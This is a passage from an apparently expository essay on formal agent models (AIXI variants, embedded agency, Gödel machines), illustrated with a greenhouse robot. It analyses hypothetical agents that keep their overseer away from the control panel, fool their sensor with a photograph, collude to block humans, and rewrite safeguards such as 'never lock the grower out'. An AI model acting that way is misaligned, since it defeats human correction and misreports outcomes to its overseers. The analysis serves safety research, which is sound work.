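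AIXI can learn some things about its hardware. If long calculations heat the greenhouse, for example, the heat will show up in its percepts. But it cannot learn that it might lose control of its own actions. *Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) gives the example of a robot cleaning up a nuclear disaster site, where radiation flips bits in its memory and makes it misbehave. AIXI plans its actions instead of predicting them, so it would keep going back into the site, each time planning to behave properly.

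Suppose one corner of the greenhouse is so hot that the machine's processor often fails there. Watering that corner saves 10 seedlings, but on half its visits the machine tips over 30 instead. Visits therefore lose 10 seedlings on average, but AIXI expects to save 10 every time. Wyeth describes a repair called "hardened AIXI", which recalculates what it had decided to do at each earlier step and, if the machine did something else, attributes the difference to the environment.

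The grower's repairs raise a similar problem. AIXI may learn that the sensor sends 0s while the grower has its control panel open, and therefore keep the grower away. But it has no hypothesis in which the grower's work changes how it chooses its later actions, so it cannot value being repaired. The premise that nothing will overwrite the program is also an alignment assumption, because an agent that cannot represent changes to its program cannot value preventing harmful ones or allowing the ones people want.

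### Policies as states of the world

*Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) removes the boundary between agent and environment in two steps. It first lets the environment modify the agent's code and memory. At each step, the agent proposes its next policy, and the environment produces the policy the agent actually gets. The paper then has the environment run the agent's program as well, so the agent has only as much time and memory as the environment provides.

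A policy is now a state of part of the world, such as the contents of a computer's memory. The best agent is the initial state $\pi_1$, at most $\tilde l$ bits long, with the highest value, where

$$V(\pi_{<t}) = \sum_{\pi_t}\rho(\pi_t \mid \pi_{<t})\,\big[\gamma_t\,u(\pi_{1:t}) + V(\pi_{1:t})\big]$$

Here $\pi_{<t}$ is the sequence of states before step $t$, and ρ gives the probability that the environment produces $\pi_t$ next. The utility function $u$ assigns a number to the whole sequence so far, and $\gamma_t$ is the weight of step $t$. The formula needs no separate terms for actions or percepts, because they are part of what happens in the world.

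One of Orseau and Ring's examples takes place in the Game of Life. The agent is a square of cells, and it gets a utility of 1 as long as a pattern they call its "heart" survives. Patterns that move in from outside can destroy the heart, so a good initial program has to avoid them. This agent has a reason to protect its hardware because its utility depends on that hardware.

After the first step, $\pi_t$ can cover the whole environment, so the grower could choose a $u$ that counts living plants directly. Putting a photograph in front of the sensor would then not increase $u$. But someone would have to define a living plant in terms of the complete state of the world. This is Hibbard's problem of matching a specification to a model, but there is far more detail to match.

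Orseau and Ring write that their equation "precisely represents the goal" of people trying to build artificial general intelligence. In the equation, ρ describes the world, $\tilde l$ limits the size of the first program, and γ sets how much each step counts. Everything else the builders want has to be in $u$, which the framework does not restrict. The framework also assumes that the builders want what the grower wants.

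The utility function need not appear inside the agent. Orseau and Ring point out that the builders make the only real choice, by selecting the initial program. If $u$ counts tomatoes, the best program might contain a goal of growing tomatoes, or habits that happen to produce them.

The model, unlike AIXI's, can represent people correcting the program. Suppose $u$ counts kilograms of tomatoes, and a program that locks its control panel will grow 100 kg. If the panel stays open, the grower will either fix a fault, which raises the harvest to 120 kg, or switch the machine to cress, which leaves no tomatoes. Leaving the panel open gives a higher expected $u$ only if the chance of a switch is below one in six. That is the wrong test for a grower who might want cress, and the error is in $u$, which counts only tomatoes.

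This generality causes problems. Orseau and Ring note that, for any reward-based agent, some environment recognises its code and always gives it a reward of 0, while giving every other agent 1. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that the most extreme version of the model is a useful theory of intelligence, because it assumes so little. *New paper* (2014), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), explains that an agent built on the model and using formal logic can also run into problems of self-reference when it reasons about its future versions.

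### One belief over actions and percepts

A more modest change keeps AIXI's planning but extends its beliefs to its own actions. Wyeth and Hutter's joint AIXI applies the universal prior to the whole sequence $a_1e_1a_2e_2\ldots$, as though one program produced both. The weight of each hypothesis then depends on how well it predicted the actions as well as the percepts:

$$\text{new weight} \propto \text{old weight} \times P(\text{actions}) \times P(\text{percepts})$$

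When AIXI updates a hypothesis's weight, it leaves out the probability the hypothesis gave to the machine's own action. Joint AIXI includes it. Suppose a lamp lights whenever the machine presses a switch. Hypothesis A always predicts the lamp correctly but gives each action the machine takes a probability of 0.5. Hypothesis B gives both the action and the lamp's response a probability of 0.9. At each step, AIXI multiplies A's weight by 1 and B's by 0.9. Joint AIXI multiplies A's by 0.5 and B's by 0.81, so it increasingly favours B, even though B is worse at predicting the lamp.

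If a program can compute the machine's habit, this need not last, because another hypothesis will predict the actions well and the lamp perfectly. But Wyeth and Hutter show that joint AIXI's beliefs can fail even when each percept just copies the latest action. For some infinite sequence of actions, the probability these beliefs assign to the correct percepts so far falls towards zero. If joint AIXI had learned the copying rule, that probability would level off above zero, as it does for AIXI.

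The theorem requires a very unusual sequence of actions, which no program can compute. Wyeth and Hutter assume an adversary chooses the actions, but joint AIXI would choose its own and might never produce such a sequence. They do not know whether joint AIXI would learn to behave well in reasonable environments.

Wyeth and Hutter also prove that if joint AIXI normalises its beliefs so that they add up to 1, it learns to predict any computable deterministic environment that never stops producing percepts. This holds even if an adversary chooses the actions. They doubt that the result extends to environments with chance events, but the question is open. The theorem does not cover the greenhouse if chance determines whether its sensor sends a 1.

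However, although joint AIXI is supposed to model itself as part of the world, it may ignore the risk of its own destruction if it plans with its normalised beliefs, as the machine with the heater did.

### Worlds that contain equally powerful agents

No program in Joint AIXI's prior can produce Joint AIXI's actions. AIXI has a similar problem if the neighbouring greenhouse also runs AIXI, because no computable environment contains such a neighbour. Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor (2015), in *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI*, consider this a fairly fundamental flaw, since the real world contains equally powerful systems.

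Reflective AIXI uses a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about what programs will output, including programs that consult the same oracle. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether it will output 1 with a probability above one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. Any fixed answer would be wrong. However, the oracle is allowed to answer at random when the true probability is exactly one half, and answering yes and no with equal probability makes it exactly one half.

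With the oracle, an agent's hypotheses can include worlds that contain agents like itself. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) uses all environments that programs with such an oracle can compute. An agent has a "grain of truth" if it gives the true environment a probability above zero. Its predictions then converge to the truth along the history it experiences, provided that the true environment, including every other agent in it, can be computed with the same oracle.

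Wyeth and Hutter consider reflective AIXI an excellent approach to embeddedness. Some reflective oracles are limit-computable, so a program can approximate their answers ever more closely, although it cannot compute how close it is. But reflective AIXI still has unlimited computing power, and Wyeth and Hutter say it is unclear how it would treat self-improvement.

### An agent that predicts itself

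Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023, has one set of beliefs about its environment and another about its own policy. It estimates the value of each possible action by predicting what it will do afterwards, then takes the best one. It plans only one step ahead, but as it learns to predict its own improved choices, its predictions can include better and better planning.

The proof that Self-AIXI eventually plans as well as AIXI assumes that Self-AIXI's own policy is among the policies it considers, but gives no example of a set of policies for which this holds. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) uses reflective oracles to provide one.

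A second assumption, which is harder to justify, is roughly that the agent does not underestimate itself much more after an unusual action than after its usual ones. Wyeth argues that this practically assumes the conclusion, and gives the example of an agent that wants to reach another island. It is an excellent swimmer, but is unsure whether it will choose to swim once it is in the water. If staying is worth 0.6, arriving 1 and drowning 0, it will jump only if it thinks it is more than 60% likely to swim. If it starts at 50%, it will stay on the first island and never learn whether it would have swum.

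Meulemans and colleagues proved that this kind of failure can persist. For some computable environment and some reference machine, Self-AIXI never converges to the plan that is best according to its own beliefs, even though those beliefs include the true environment. *A Model-Free Universal AI* replaces the doubtful assumption with occasional random actions, and proves that the agent then becomes nearly optimal in the long run. These random actions would sometimes make the islander jump, but they might also make it sink.

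An agent that planned all its later actions would jump without hesitation. But it would also keep returning to the hot corner of the greenhouse, because it would assume it could carry out its plans. Wyeth therefore favours planning one step ahead with a reflective oracle and a single belief over actions and percepts. Such an agent can learn that its actions go wrong in the corner, but it sometimes distrusts itself without good reason.

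### Beliefs about whole universes

Meulemans and colleagues' framework, embedded universal predictive intelligence, also uses a single belief over actions and percepts. Each hypothesis is a "universe", a program that produces both the agent's behaviour and everything else. The agent treats its own action as evidence about which universe it is in.

This can change how it treats similar agents. Suppose two greenhouse machines share a water tank:

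| | Other machine saves water | Other machine pumps extra |
|---|---|---|
| This machine saves water | 80 | 20 |
| This machine pumps extra | 100 | 50 |

The numbers are this machine's rewards. Pumping brings more reward whatever the other machine does. But if the machine treats its own choice as evidence that the other will choose the same, saving is better once it assigns a probability above about 73% to the choices matching. The universal prior gives such beliefs some support, because a program that uses the same code for both machines can be much shorter than one that describes two unrelated machines. However, the machines would be cooperating to increase their own rewards, so if both sensors are easy to fool, they could also cooperate to keep the growers away from the sensors.

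The agent includes itself among its hypotheses by using either a reflective oracle or a new device, the reflective universal inductor. The inductor makes predictions about worlds in which agents use those same predictions, and Meulemans and colleagues prove that a consistent version exists. It allows only a limited number of queries for each action, so an agent using it must approximate full planning by looking further ahead as time goes on. The agent must also give every possible history a probability above zero, because an agent that was certain it would not take an action could not calculate what would follow from it.

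Both devices make the agents' predictions of one another consistent by giving every agent the same oracle. Meulemans and colleagues call this a crucial assumption. Even with a shared oracle, an agent can remain stuck in a bad habit. For example, the machine that waters at six may come to treat any other watering time as evidence that it is in a universe where the plants will die whatever it does. Meulemans and colleagues acknowledge that learning from one's own actions could make such dogmatic beliefs worse.

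### What the goal can refer to

| Agent | What it values | What its guarantee needs |
|---|---|---|
| Space-time embedded | Any feature of the world's states | None given for learning |
| Joint AIXI | Rewards in percepts | Normalisation and a deterministic environment |
| Reflective AIXI | Rewards in percepts | A shared reflective oracle |
| Self-AIXI | Rewards in percepts | Its own policy among its hypotheses, plus random exploration |
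| Embedded universal predictive intelligence | Rewards in percepts | A shared oracle and, with the inductor, ever longer planning |

Only Orseau and Ring's model changes what a goal can be about, and it leaves the builders to choose the goal. The other four fix problems with the agent's beliefs or planning, and their guarantees hold whether a machine's 1s come from healthy plants or from a photograph.

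Wyeth expects a full theory of embedded agency to solve nearly everything except alignment, which would "hopefully be a corollary". Demski and Garrabrant count learning people's values and getting an agent to accept modifications among the open problems of embedded agency. The existing theorems fit the second view better, because none of them restricts the agent's goal. Meulemans and colleagues also leave out changes to the agent's policy, whether by the agent or by its environment. Their theory covers a machine predicting a neighbour that is predicting it in turn, but not a grower using the control panel to change the machine's policy.

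## The Gödel machine: how a proof permits a rewrite

Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent never needs to rewrite itself, because it starts out optimal. A real greenhouse machine would start with a mediocre program on a limited computer, and the grower would want it to improve. For this situation, *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a machine that may rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that approves rewrites, but only after proving that the rewrite will bring more utility than carrying on as it is. The machine is named after Kurt Gödel, the logician who constructed formulas that refer to themselves.

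### The parts of the machine

The version of December 2006 describes a computer with a single life of $T$ cycles. In each cycle, the hardware carries out one elementary operation, which changes the machine's state $s$. The state is a string of bits that holds everything in memory, and several stretches of it have names:

| Name | Contents |
|---|---|
| *time* | The number of the current cycle |
| *x* | The latest input from the environment |
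| *y* | The machine's output |
| *p* | The software now running |
| *proof* | The proof under construction |
| *switchprog* | A program that would carry out a proposed rewrite of *p* |
| *switchbit* | 0, until the machine decides to run *switchprog* |

The initial software has two parts that run side by side. The problem solver, $e(1)$, interacts with the environment and can be any method, good or bad, such as an ordinary learning algorithm. The proof searcher looks for rewrites and for proofs that they are worth making.

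The designer also supplies a utility function. Schmidhuber's main example is the expected total reward from the current cycle to the end of the machine's life:

$$u(s, Env) = \mathbb{E}_{\mu}\left[\sum_{\tau = time}^{T} r(\tau)\ \Big|\ s, Env\right]$$

Here $Env$ is the state of the environment, $r(\tau)$ is the reward at cycle τ, and μ is the unknown distribution that governs how the environment responds. Searching for proofs takes up cycles in which the machine could be earning reward, so this function also accounts for the reward lost during the search. A designer could instead choose the worst-case reward, or anything else that can be written as a formula.

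Every proof starts from an axiom system that the designer has written into *p*. It contains six kinds of axiom:

- Hardware axioms state how each operation changes the state.
- Reward axioms state what each input is worth and what computing and acting cost.
- Environment axioms restrict how inputs can depend on earlier outputs.
- Uncertainty and string axioms supply arithmetic, probability theory and rules for handling strings of bits.
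- Initial-state axioms state what the memory contained at cycle 1, including the program itself.
- Utility axioms state the goal.

A program can produce a complete description of itself without storing an endless series of nested descriptions. It stores a template of its own text, along with instructions for inserting the template into itself, and follows them to print its whole text whenever a proof requires it.

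### How the machine builds a proof

The searcher runs small programs called proof techniques, which build proofs line by line. A proof technique can read any part of the state and do ordinary calculations, but it has only six special instructions for working on the proof and the proposed rewrite:

| Instruction | Effect |
|---|---|
| *get-axiom(n)* | Adds the *n*-th axiom to the proof |
| *apply-rule(k, m, n)* | Applies the *k*-th rule of inference to lines *m* and *n* and adds the result |
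| *delete-theorem(m)* | Deletes line *m* to free memory |
| *set-switchprog(m, n)* | Copies a stretch of the technique's working memory into *switchprog* |
| *check()* | Tests whether the last line permits the rewrite and, if so, starts it |
| *state2theorem(m, n)* | Adds a line recording what bits *m* to *n* of the state contain at a particular time |

The searcher stops any technique that tries to apply a rule to lines the rule does not fit. Every line is therefore an axiom, a record of the machine's own memory, or a valid consequence of earlier lines, so the finished proof needs no further checking.

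The last instruction in the table lets a proof use facts that the axioms could not contain, such as an input of 1 from the sensor this morning. It does not read any part of memory that might change while being read, because the resulting record could be wrong.

### The target theorem

A proof permits a rewrite only if its last line is a target theorem, which has the form

$$u\big[s(t_1)\oplus(switchbit(t_1)=1),\,Env(t_1)\big] \;>\; u\big[s(t_1)\oplus(switchbit(t_1)=0),\,Env(t_1)\big]$$

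The expression $s(t_1)\oplus(switchbit(t_1)=1)$ stands for the machine's state at time $t_1$ with *switchbit* set to 1. The target theorem means that running *switchprog* at $t_1$ brings more utility than continuing to run *p*.

Suppose the greenhouse machine recalculates its whole watering plan before every pot, so it fails to reach some pots before noon. A proof technique writes a *switchprog* that would make the machine calculate the plan once a day. The technique uses the hardware axioms and a record of the present code to derive how many cycles this would save, and the reward and environment axioms to derive that watering more pots before noon would bring more reward. The last line of the proof is a target theorem with $t_1$ = 7,500,000.

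The time $t_1$ is a deadline, because a rewrite that is useful now might be useless later. If the technique calls *check()* before $t_1$, say at cycle 7,400,000, the instruction sets *switchbit* to 1, waits until $t_1$ has passed and hands control to *switchprog*. If the deadline has already passed, *check()* does nothing and the searcher must find a new proof. No other instruction can set *switchbit* or start *switchprog*.

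Once it is running, *switchprog* can change almost everything, including the problem solver, the searcher, the axioms and the gate, except for a few parts that the hardware controls, such as the clock. It can even replace the utility function, but the proof has to show that this is an improvement according to the old one. The machine therefore cannot adopt a bogus function that assigns huge rewards for nothing. Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent keeps its goal for the same reason.

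### The Global Optimality Theorem

The machine carries out the first rewrite that it can prove useful, even though the searcher might have found a much better one later. Schmidhuber's Global Optimality Theorem justifies this choice. If the utility function can be formalised and the axiom system is consistent, then whenever the machine runs a *switchprog* because it has proved a target theorem, running it has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce an alternative.

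The proof is short and depends on what happens if *switchbit* stays at 0. The machine then goes on running *p*, which contains the searcher, and the searcher may later find other rewrites and carry them out. The utility of continuing unchanged therefore already includes the benefit of every rewrite that the searcher would find later. If waiting for one of them were better, the target theorem would be false, and the machine could not have proved it. (Strictly, this last step requires the axiom system to be sound, not just consistent.)

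For example, suppose the greenhouse machine averages a reward of 0.8 a day and has 100 days left. It has found rewrite A, which would raise the average to 0.85. If the searcher keeps running, it will find rewrite B after five days, which would raise the average to 0.95. One version of A deletes the searcher to save memory, and the other keeps it:

| Choice | First 5 days | Remaining 95 days | Total |
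|---|---|---|---|
| Continue unchanged, then adopt B | 4 | 90.25 | 94.25 |
| Adopt A and delete the searcher | 4.25 | 80.75 | 85 |
| Adopt A, keep the searcher, then adopt B | 4.25 | 90.25 | 94.5 |

If the machine compared A only with its present way of watering, it would accept either version, because both beat a total of 80. But the target theorem is true only for the version that keeps the searcher.

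In this theorem, a rewrite is "globally optimal" only relative to what this particular searcher would find if it kept going. A far better program does not count if the searcher would never reach it, so a machine with a poor searcher can make a globally optimal switch to a poor program.

A proof can show that a rewrite has higher utility than continuing the search without calculating either utility. Schmidhuber gives the example of a rewrite that doubles the speed of one of the searcher's subroutines. Making the change takes almost no time compared with the machine's lifetime, so it may be easy to prove that the change is worthwhile without predicting anything the searcher will find.

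Small rewrites can also be easier to justify than large ones. In another of Schmidhuber's examples, an agent has an empty fridge at 8 p.m. and the shops close at 8.30. The agent does not have time to work out the best route, but it can prove that it should set off now and leave the details for later. This example relaxes the target theorem from > to ≥, which permits any rewrite that provably does not make things worse.

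The theorem also applies to changes in how the machine changes itself. If a rewrite replaces the proof searcher, the utility of switching includes the effects of everything the new searcher later does. One proof therefore covers the whole chain of later rewrites, and the machine does not need a second system to supervise the first. However, later versions may stop requiring proofs. Schmidhuber expects most machines to keep some kind of proof search, but notes that a machine may delete it in a world where the best policy is to repeat one rewarding action forever. A greenhouse machine that has put up the photograph might delete its proof search for this reason.

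### The order of the search

There are infinitely many proof techniques, and no general way to tell in advance which of them will finish. The initial searcher therefore runs them in phases, with time limits that increase from one phase to the next. It assigns each technique $w$ a probability $P(w)$, which is lower for longer techniques. In phase $i$, it runs every technique whose probability is at least $2^{-i}$ for up to $2^i P(w)$ steps.

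Suppose the programming language has two instructions, and each extra instruction halves a technique's probability. A technique with 10 instructions then has a probability of 1/1,024. It runs for one step in phase 10, two steps in phase 11, and so on. If it needs 1,000 steps to produce its proof, it will finish in phase 20, when the limit is 1,024 steps. The probabilities of all the techniques add up to at most 1, so phase $i$ takes at most $2^i$ steps. The whole search therefore takes at most about 2.1 million steps, about 2,100 times as many as running this technique alone.

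If a harder problem takes the same technique a million steps, the search takes at most about 2.1 billion, again about 2,100 times as long. The search is called optimal up to a constant factor because it takes at most a fixed multiple of the fastest technique's time, and that multiple does not grow with the difficulty of the problem.

For a technique with 50 instructions, the multiple is over two quadrillion, yet the search is still optimal in this sense. Schmidhuber answers that the searcher is part of *p*, so the machine can rewrite it to reduce the multiple if it can prove that doing so is useful. But it has to find that first proof with the slow searcher.

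### Proofs in AIXI(t,l)

AIXI(t,l), the computable version of AIXI, also relies on proofs, but it uses them to choose between programs instead of rewriting one. At each cycle, every candidate program outputs an action and an estimate of the reward from then on. AIXI(t,l) takes the action with the highest estimate.

A bad program could win simply by claiming a huge reward. Hutter therefore admits a program $p$ only if there is a proof that it never overrates itself:

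$$w_k^p \le V_k^{p\xi} \quad \text{for every cycle } k \text{ and every history}$$

Here $w_k^p$ is the program's claim, and $V_k^{p\xi}$ is its expected reward under ξ, AIXI's mixture of all computable environments. Suppose one program has an expected reward of 80 and a claim of 70, a second has an expected reward of 60 and a claim of 100, and a third has an expected reward of 90 and a claim of 0. AIXI(t,l) excludes the second because its claim exceeds its expected reward. It then follows the first rather than the third, which would be the best choice but cannot justify a higher claim. Hutter lists this as a limitation, since some programs might find good actions quickly but take unreasonably long to justify them.

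Before its first action, AIXI(t,l) generates every string of $l_P$ bits and checks whether it is a proof that some program never overrates itself. It keeps the programs that pass and are no longer than $l$ bits. At each cycle, it runs all of them for up to $t$ steps, and the claim of any program that runs out of time counts as 0. The costs are roughly

$$\text{set-up: } l_P^2\cdot 2^{l_P} \qquad\qquad \text{each cycle: } 2^{l}\cdot t$$

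With $l$ = 100, there could be about $10^{30}$ programs to run at every cycle. The set-up takes far longer, because a proof about a program is typically much longer than the program.

Hutter proves that AIXI(t,l) always has a justified lower bound on its expected reward at least as high as that of any program within the limits on length, time and proof size. The Gödel machine has no comparable guarantee, because its theorem covers only the rewrites it makes, and it may never make any.

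The main difference is that AIXI(t,l) can never change its own proof search or selection rule, so it can't reduce the computation time they require. A Gödel machine could use AIXI(t,l) as its initial problem solver and then abandon it. Schmidhuber describes a world where the best policy is to press a lever repeatedly. AIXI(t,l) would have to complete its set-up before pressing the lever. If the Gödel machine's axioms describe the lever, a short proof could show that it should interrupt the set-up and start pressing. The axioms then contain knowledge that AIXI(t,l) would have to learn.

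### Improvements the machine has to ignore

Gödel proved that any consistent axiom system of this kind that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. The statement that a particular rewrite is useful could be one of them. If so, the machine will never make that rewrite, even with unlimited computing power. With limited time and memory, it will also miss improvements whose proofs are too long for it to find.

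Schmidhuber acknowledges that for some environments and utility functions, the machine can never prove any target theorem. In those cases it runs its initial problem solver for its whole lifetime and gains nothing from the time it spends searching for proofs.

Rice's theorem, a result in computability theory, implies that no procedure can decide for every possible program whether it would do better than the present one. Schmidhuber replies that the theorem is about infinite classes of functions, whereas a real machine deals with a limited number of events. This is a good reply, because the lack of a general procedure does not prevent the machine from proving that a particular rewrite is useful. However, the reply gives no reason to expect that such proofs will be common.

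The machine also cannot compute uncomputable functions by rewriting itself. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) distinguishes a proof that a rewrite raises utility from a proof that the agent can solve problems outside the class its resources allow.

Schmidhuber argues that these limits should not worry anyone, because people cannot do much either when nobody can prove that a rewrite is useful. But people seem able to make improvements without proof. A grower who tries a new watering time for a month and then keeps it has quite possibly made one. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Statistical Gödel Machines* that proofs of improvement are hard to obtain for learning systems evaluated with noisy data. According to *Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026), the Gödel machine's modern successors still modify themselves but replace proof with empirical or learned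 measures of improvement.

### Attempts to build one

*A Family of Gödel Machine Implementations* (Steunebrink and Schmidhuber, 2011) addresses how to build the machine. Two years later, Bas Steunebrink described the state of the work in an interview, *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming* (Muehlhauser, 2013). By then he had written Sleight, a system in which running programs can inspect and change their own code and each other's. Sleight divides their work into tiny blocks and allows an interruption between any two, which provides about 50 million opportunities a second for self-inspection on an ordinary desktop computer.

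Steunebrink considered that part of the problem solved, but he was still working on how to describe the system's own operation within a program it was running. He also did not know how well existing theorem provers would work. They are usually designed for reasoning about facts that stay fixed, whereas a Gödel machine's prover has to reason about a running program that contains the prover. He mentioned the Löbian obstacle as another possible difficulty.

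*A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026), an invited paper for the logic conference LICS, describes a working system that is narrower but requires a proof for each change. A person, a language model or a search procedure proposes a change along with a proof, and a small trusted program checks the proof. The proofs are written in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step.

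In Amin's example, the system is an interpreter, a program that runs other programs, and the proposed changes alter its rule for applying one thing to another. One proposal lets programs apply a number, so that (2 3 4) evaluates to 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. The gate accepts this change because it comes with a proof that existing programs will behave as before. For example, (+ 1 2) still gives 3. Another proposal would double every numerical result. The gate rejects it because (+ 1 2) would give 6, so no such proof exists.

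The proof must show that a change preserves existing behaviour, not that the change is useful. The gate would therefore accept a pointless addition and reject a change that replaced a bad watering routine with a better one. This condition is much easier to state and check than a target theorem because it does not involve utility or anything outside the computer. The gate's own rules can also change, but only if another gate one level up approves the change.

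### The claim for language models

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, argue that a scheme for self-improving AI can inherit the Global Optimality Theorem. In their basic scheme, a program simulates its own code for a limited number of steps, evaluates the result and modifies the code. The theorem carries over if the scheme meets these conditions:

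1. The axiom system is consistent.
2. The utility function can be formalised.
3. The evaluator accepts a rewrite only if it comes with a valid proof of a target theorem whose deadline has not passed.
4. The modifier searches for such proofs in the same order as the Gödel machine, and leaves the code alone until it finds one.

A program that meets these conditions is a Gödel machine in a different form, and Zhang and colleagues prove that the two make the same sequence of rewrites. The result therefore does not cover a language model that edits its own code when it judges the new version to be better. Zhang and colleagues conclude that current models show only "quasi-introspection". There is no evidence that these models have the complete access to their own workings that the formal scheme requires, or that they can change all of them.

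They also prove that in their scheme, some sequence of rewrites can change any part of the program. A rule that the designers write into the code, such as "never lock the grower out", is therefore safe only as long as the evaluator protects it, and the program can rewrite the evaluator too. The program may never remove the rule, but an unconditional guarantee would require hardware or some other safeguard that the program cannot change.

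### How strong proof search has become

In 2006, Schmidhuber answered the objection that computers could not prove nontrivial theorems without human help at crucial points. Computers have since become far better at proving theorems on their own. Lean FRO, the organisation that develops Lean, lists among its January 2026 milestones that the system AxiomProver solved 8 of the 12 problems in the Putnam, an undergraduate mathematics competition.

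For the same month, Lean FRO also lists proofs of previously open problems posed by Paul Erdős. People and AI systems developed these proofs together and formalised them in Lean. The search was not fully automatic, but the difficulty of finding and checking proofs is now a much weaker reason to dismiss the Gödel machine than it was in 2006.

A Gödel machine that used a language model as its searcher would face difficulties that do not arise in pure mathematics. Its initial-state axioms would have to include the model's billions of parameters. It would also have to compare each rewrite with what the model might find if it kept searching, and finish the proof before the deadline. It could avoid predicting the model's discoveries by using proofs like the one about doubling a subroutine's speed, but these would justify only improvements of that kind.

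Mathematicians can also state exactly what they want to prove. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) formally states the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, using only mathematical definitions. To state that a new watering routine is better, somebody would first have to write axioms about the greenhouse.

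## What the Gödel machine's axioms must say about the world and about people

Schmidhuber gives an example of a reward axiom that would need almost no changes to work in a greenhouse. Bits 17 and 18 of the machine's memory hold an input, and the total reward goes up by 3 whenever they read 11:

$$s_{17:18}(t_2)=\text{11}\;\;\rightarrow\;\;R(t_1,t_2)=R(t_1,t_2-1)+3$$

$R(t_1,t_2)$ is the reward collected between cycles $t_1$ and $t_2$. The example assumes that only external inputs can change these two bits, so the machine's software cannot write 11 into its own memory. But a photograph in front of the sensor also produces an external input, so the assumption can hold even if the plants die.

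### True axioms and a bad rewrite

Suppose the sensor sends 11 once a day if it reads the plants as healthy. The machine has 100 days left and three options:

| Option | Good readings | Reward | Days with healthy plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the program alone | 80 | 240 | 80 |
| Tend the plants better | 90 | 270 | 90 |
| Alter the sensor | 100 | 300 | 0 |

If the environment axioms are true and complete, the machine can derive every number in this table. Its utility function uses only the rewards, so the best rewrite it can prove useful is the one that puts up the photograph. More accurate axioms about the sensor only make that proof easier to find.

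The machine can even reject the rewrite the grower would choose, because the target theorem requires a rewrite to be worth more than continuing the search. Suppose the searcher would discover the photograph after five days. Continuing unchanged is worth 297, with 12 from the first five days and 285 from the rest. A rewrite that tends the plants better but deletes the searcher is worth only 270, so the machine rejects it. If the rewrite keeps the searcher, it is worth 298.5 and the machine accepts it, but the plants get better care for only five days.

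### False axioms that never contradict each other

The designer could try to prevent this by leaving photographs out of the axioms. But the machine can't prove that better tending raises the reward unless some axiom states when the sensor sends 11. A simple choice would be "the sensor sends 11 on exactly the days when the plants are healthy". From this, the machine can prove that better tending is worth 270. If no axiom mentions photographs, it can't prove that using them would raise the reward, so the grower gets 90 days of healthy plants.

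However, the axiom is false, and the grower is safe only as long as the machine does not combine it with certain true statements. For example, if the designer adds the true statement that the sensor sends 11 whenever a picture of leaves fills its view, the machine can prove that showing the sensor such a picture makes the plants healthy.

False axioms can also lead to rewrites that are bad by the machine's own utility function. Suppose an axiom states that doubling the fertiliser will produce 95 good readings, when it will burn the roots and produce 40. The machine proves that the change will yield a utility of 285, makes it, and gets 120. The Global Optimality Theorem, as Schmidhuber states it, covers this rewrite because it requires the axioms only to be consistent, but its proof needs them to be true.

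The machine can record its actual readings and use them in proofs, but this does not reliably expose the error. If the axiom had stated that the sensor would certainly send 11 every day, the first bad reading would make the system inconsistent, and any rewrite might then pass the gate. Schmidhuber points out that probabilistic axioms avoid such contradictions, because a prediction with a probability below 1 can fail without being refuted. But a false axiom can then remain consistent with any number of bad readings. The machine may also rewrite its axioms, but in Schmidhuber's example it replaces them with theorems derived from the old ones, which can contain the same error.

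A more cautious designer could write environment axioms that allow many possible worlds, and have the machine infer from its readings which is likely. Schmidhuber's suggestions range from all computable probability distributions to an environment that is known exactly. His Speed Prior falls between these and gives a low probability to environments that are hard to compute. Weaker axioms are less likely to be false, but less can be proved from them. For any rewrite, some computable world gives no reward after the machine makes that rewrite, so no proof can show that the rewrite helps in every world. The machine therefore needs weights for the worlds, and choosing them raises the same problem as choosing AIXI's prior. With a dogmatic prior, the machine could prove that it should water only at six in the morning.

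### What the other axioms assume

The axioms for arithmetic, probability and strings are the least worrying because they come from textbooks. But a probability derived with them is only as accurate as the assumptions behind it. In one of Schmidhuber's sample theorems, the probability that a certain input will arrive within 15,597 cycles is above 0.998. This is true only if the environment axioms are right about where inputs come from.

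A designer can check the initial-state axioms against the machine's memory, but these axioms describe only the machine. Facts about which plants were alive at the start must come from the environment axioms or from later inputs.

The hardware axioms can contain an assumption about people. If they state that only the circuits and the inputs can change the memory, they rule out a grower opening the control panel and editing the program. The machine then cannot prove that leaving the panel accessible is useful, for much the same reason that AIXI cannot value being repaired. To include repairs, the designer would have to write axioms about what the grower might change and when.

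Hardware also makes mistakes. Schmidhuber suggests that probabilistic hardware axioms may be the most realistic, and notes that no theorem would then be certain. If the computer has a one-in-a-million chance of corrupting each line of a proof, a proof of 100,000 lines has about a 10% chance of containing an error.

### Defining an edible crop

Schmidhuber's utility function, $u(s, Env)$, can depend on the state of the environment, so a designer could make it count healthy plants directly instead of adding up rewards. Altering the sensor would then be worth 0, and tending the plants better would be worth 90. If the axioms about the environment were true, the machine would tend the plants.

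The grower wants food, though, so the designer has to define "edible crop" using only symbols whose meaning the axioms specify. "Kilograms of tomatoes" includes rotten ones. If the designer adds a test for colour, the machine can pass it with dye. If they add a list of banned chemicals, a new pesticide may not be on it. The grower means roughly that people can eat the tomatoes without being harmed, and defining that fully requires axioms about human bodies.

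Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, says that one formal proposal involving biology would require about a thousand years of progress in microbiology. The grower needs much less knowledge, because they can recognise a good tomato without defining one. The designer could make utility depend on the grower's verdict, but the machine would then have a reason to influence that verdict. An agent that learns its utility from the grower would still need axioms relating the grower's behaviour to what the grower wants.

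### Changing the goal, deleting code and building hardware

The Gödel machine can change its utility function only if it proves that the change has higher expected utility under the old one. This prevents arbitrary changes of goal, but if an axiom is false, the machine can still replace a good goal with a bad one.

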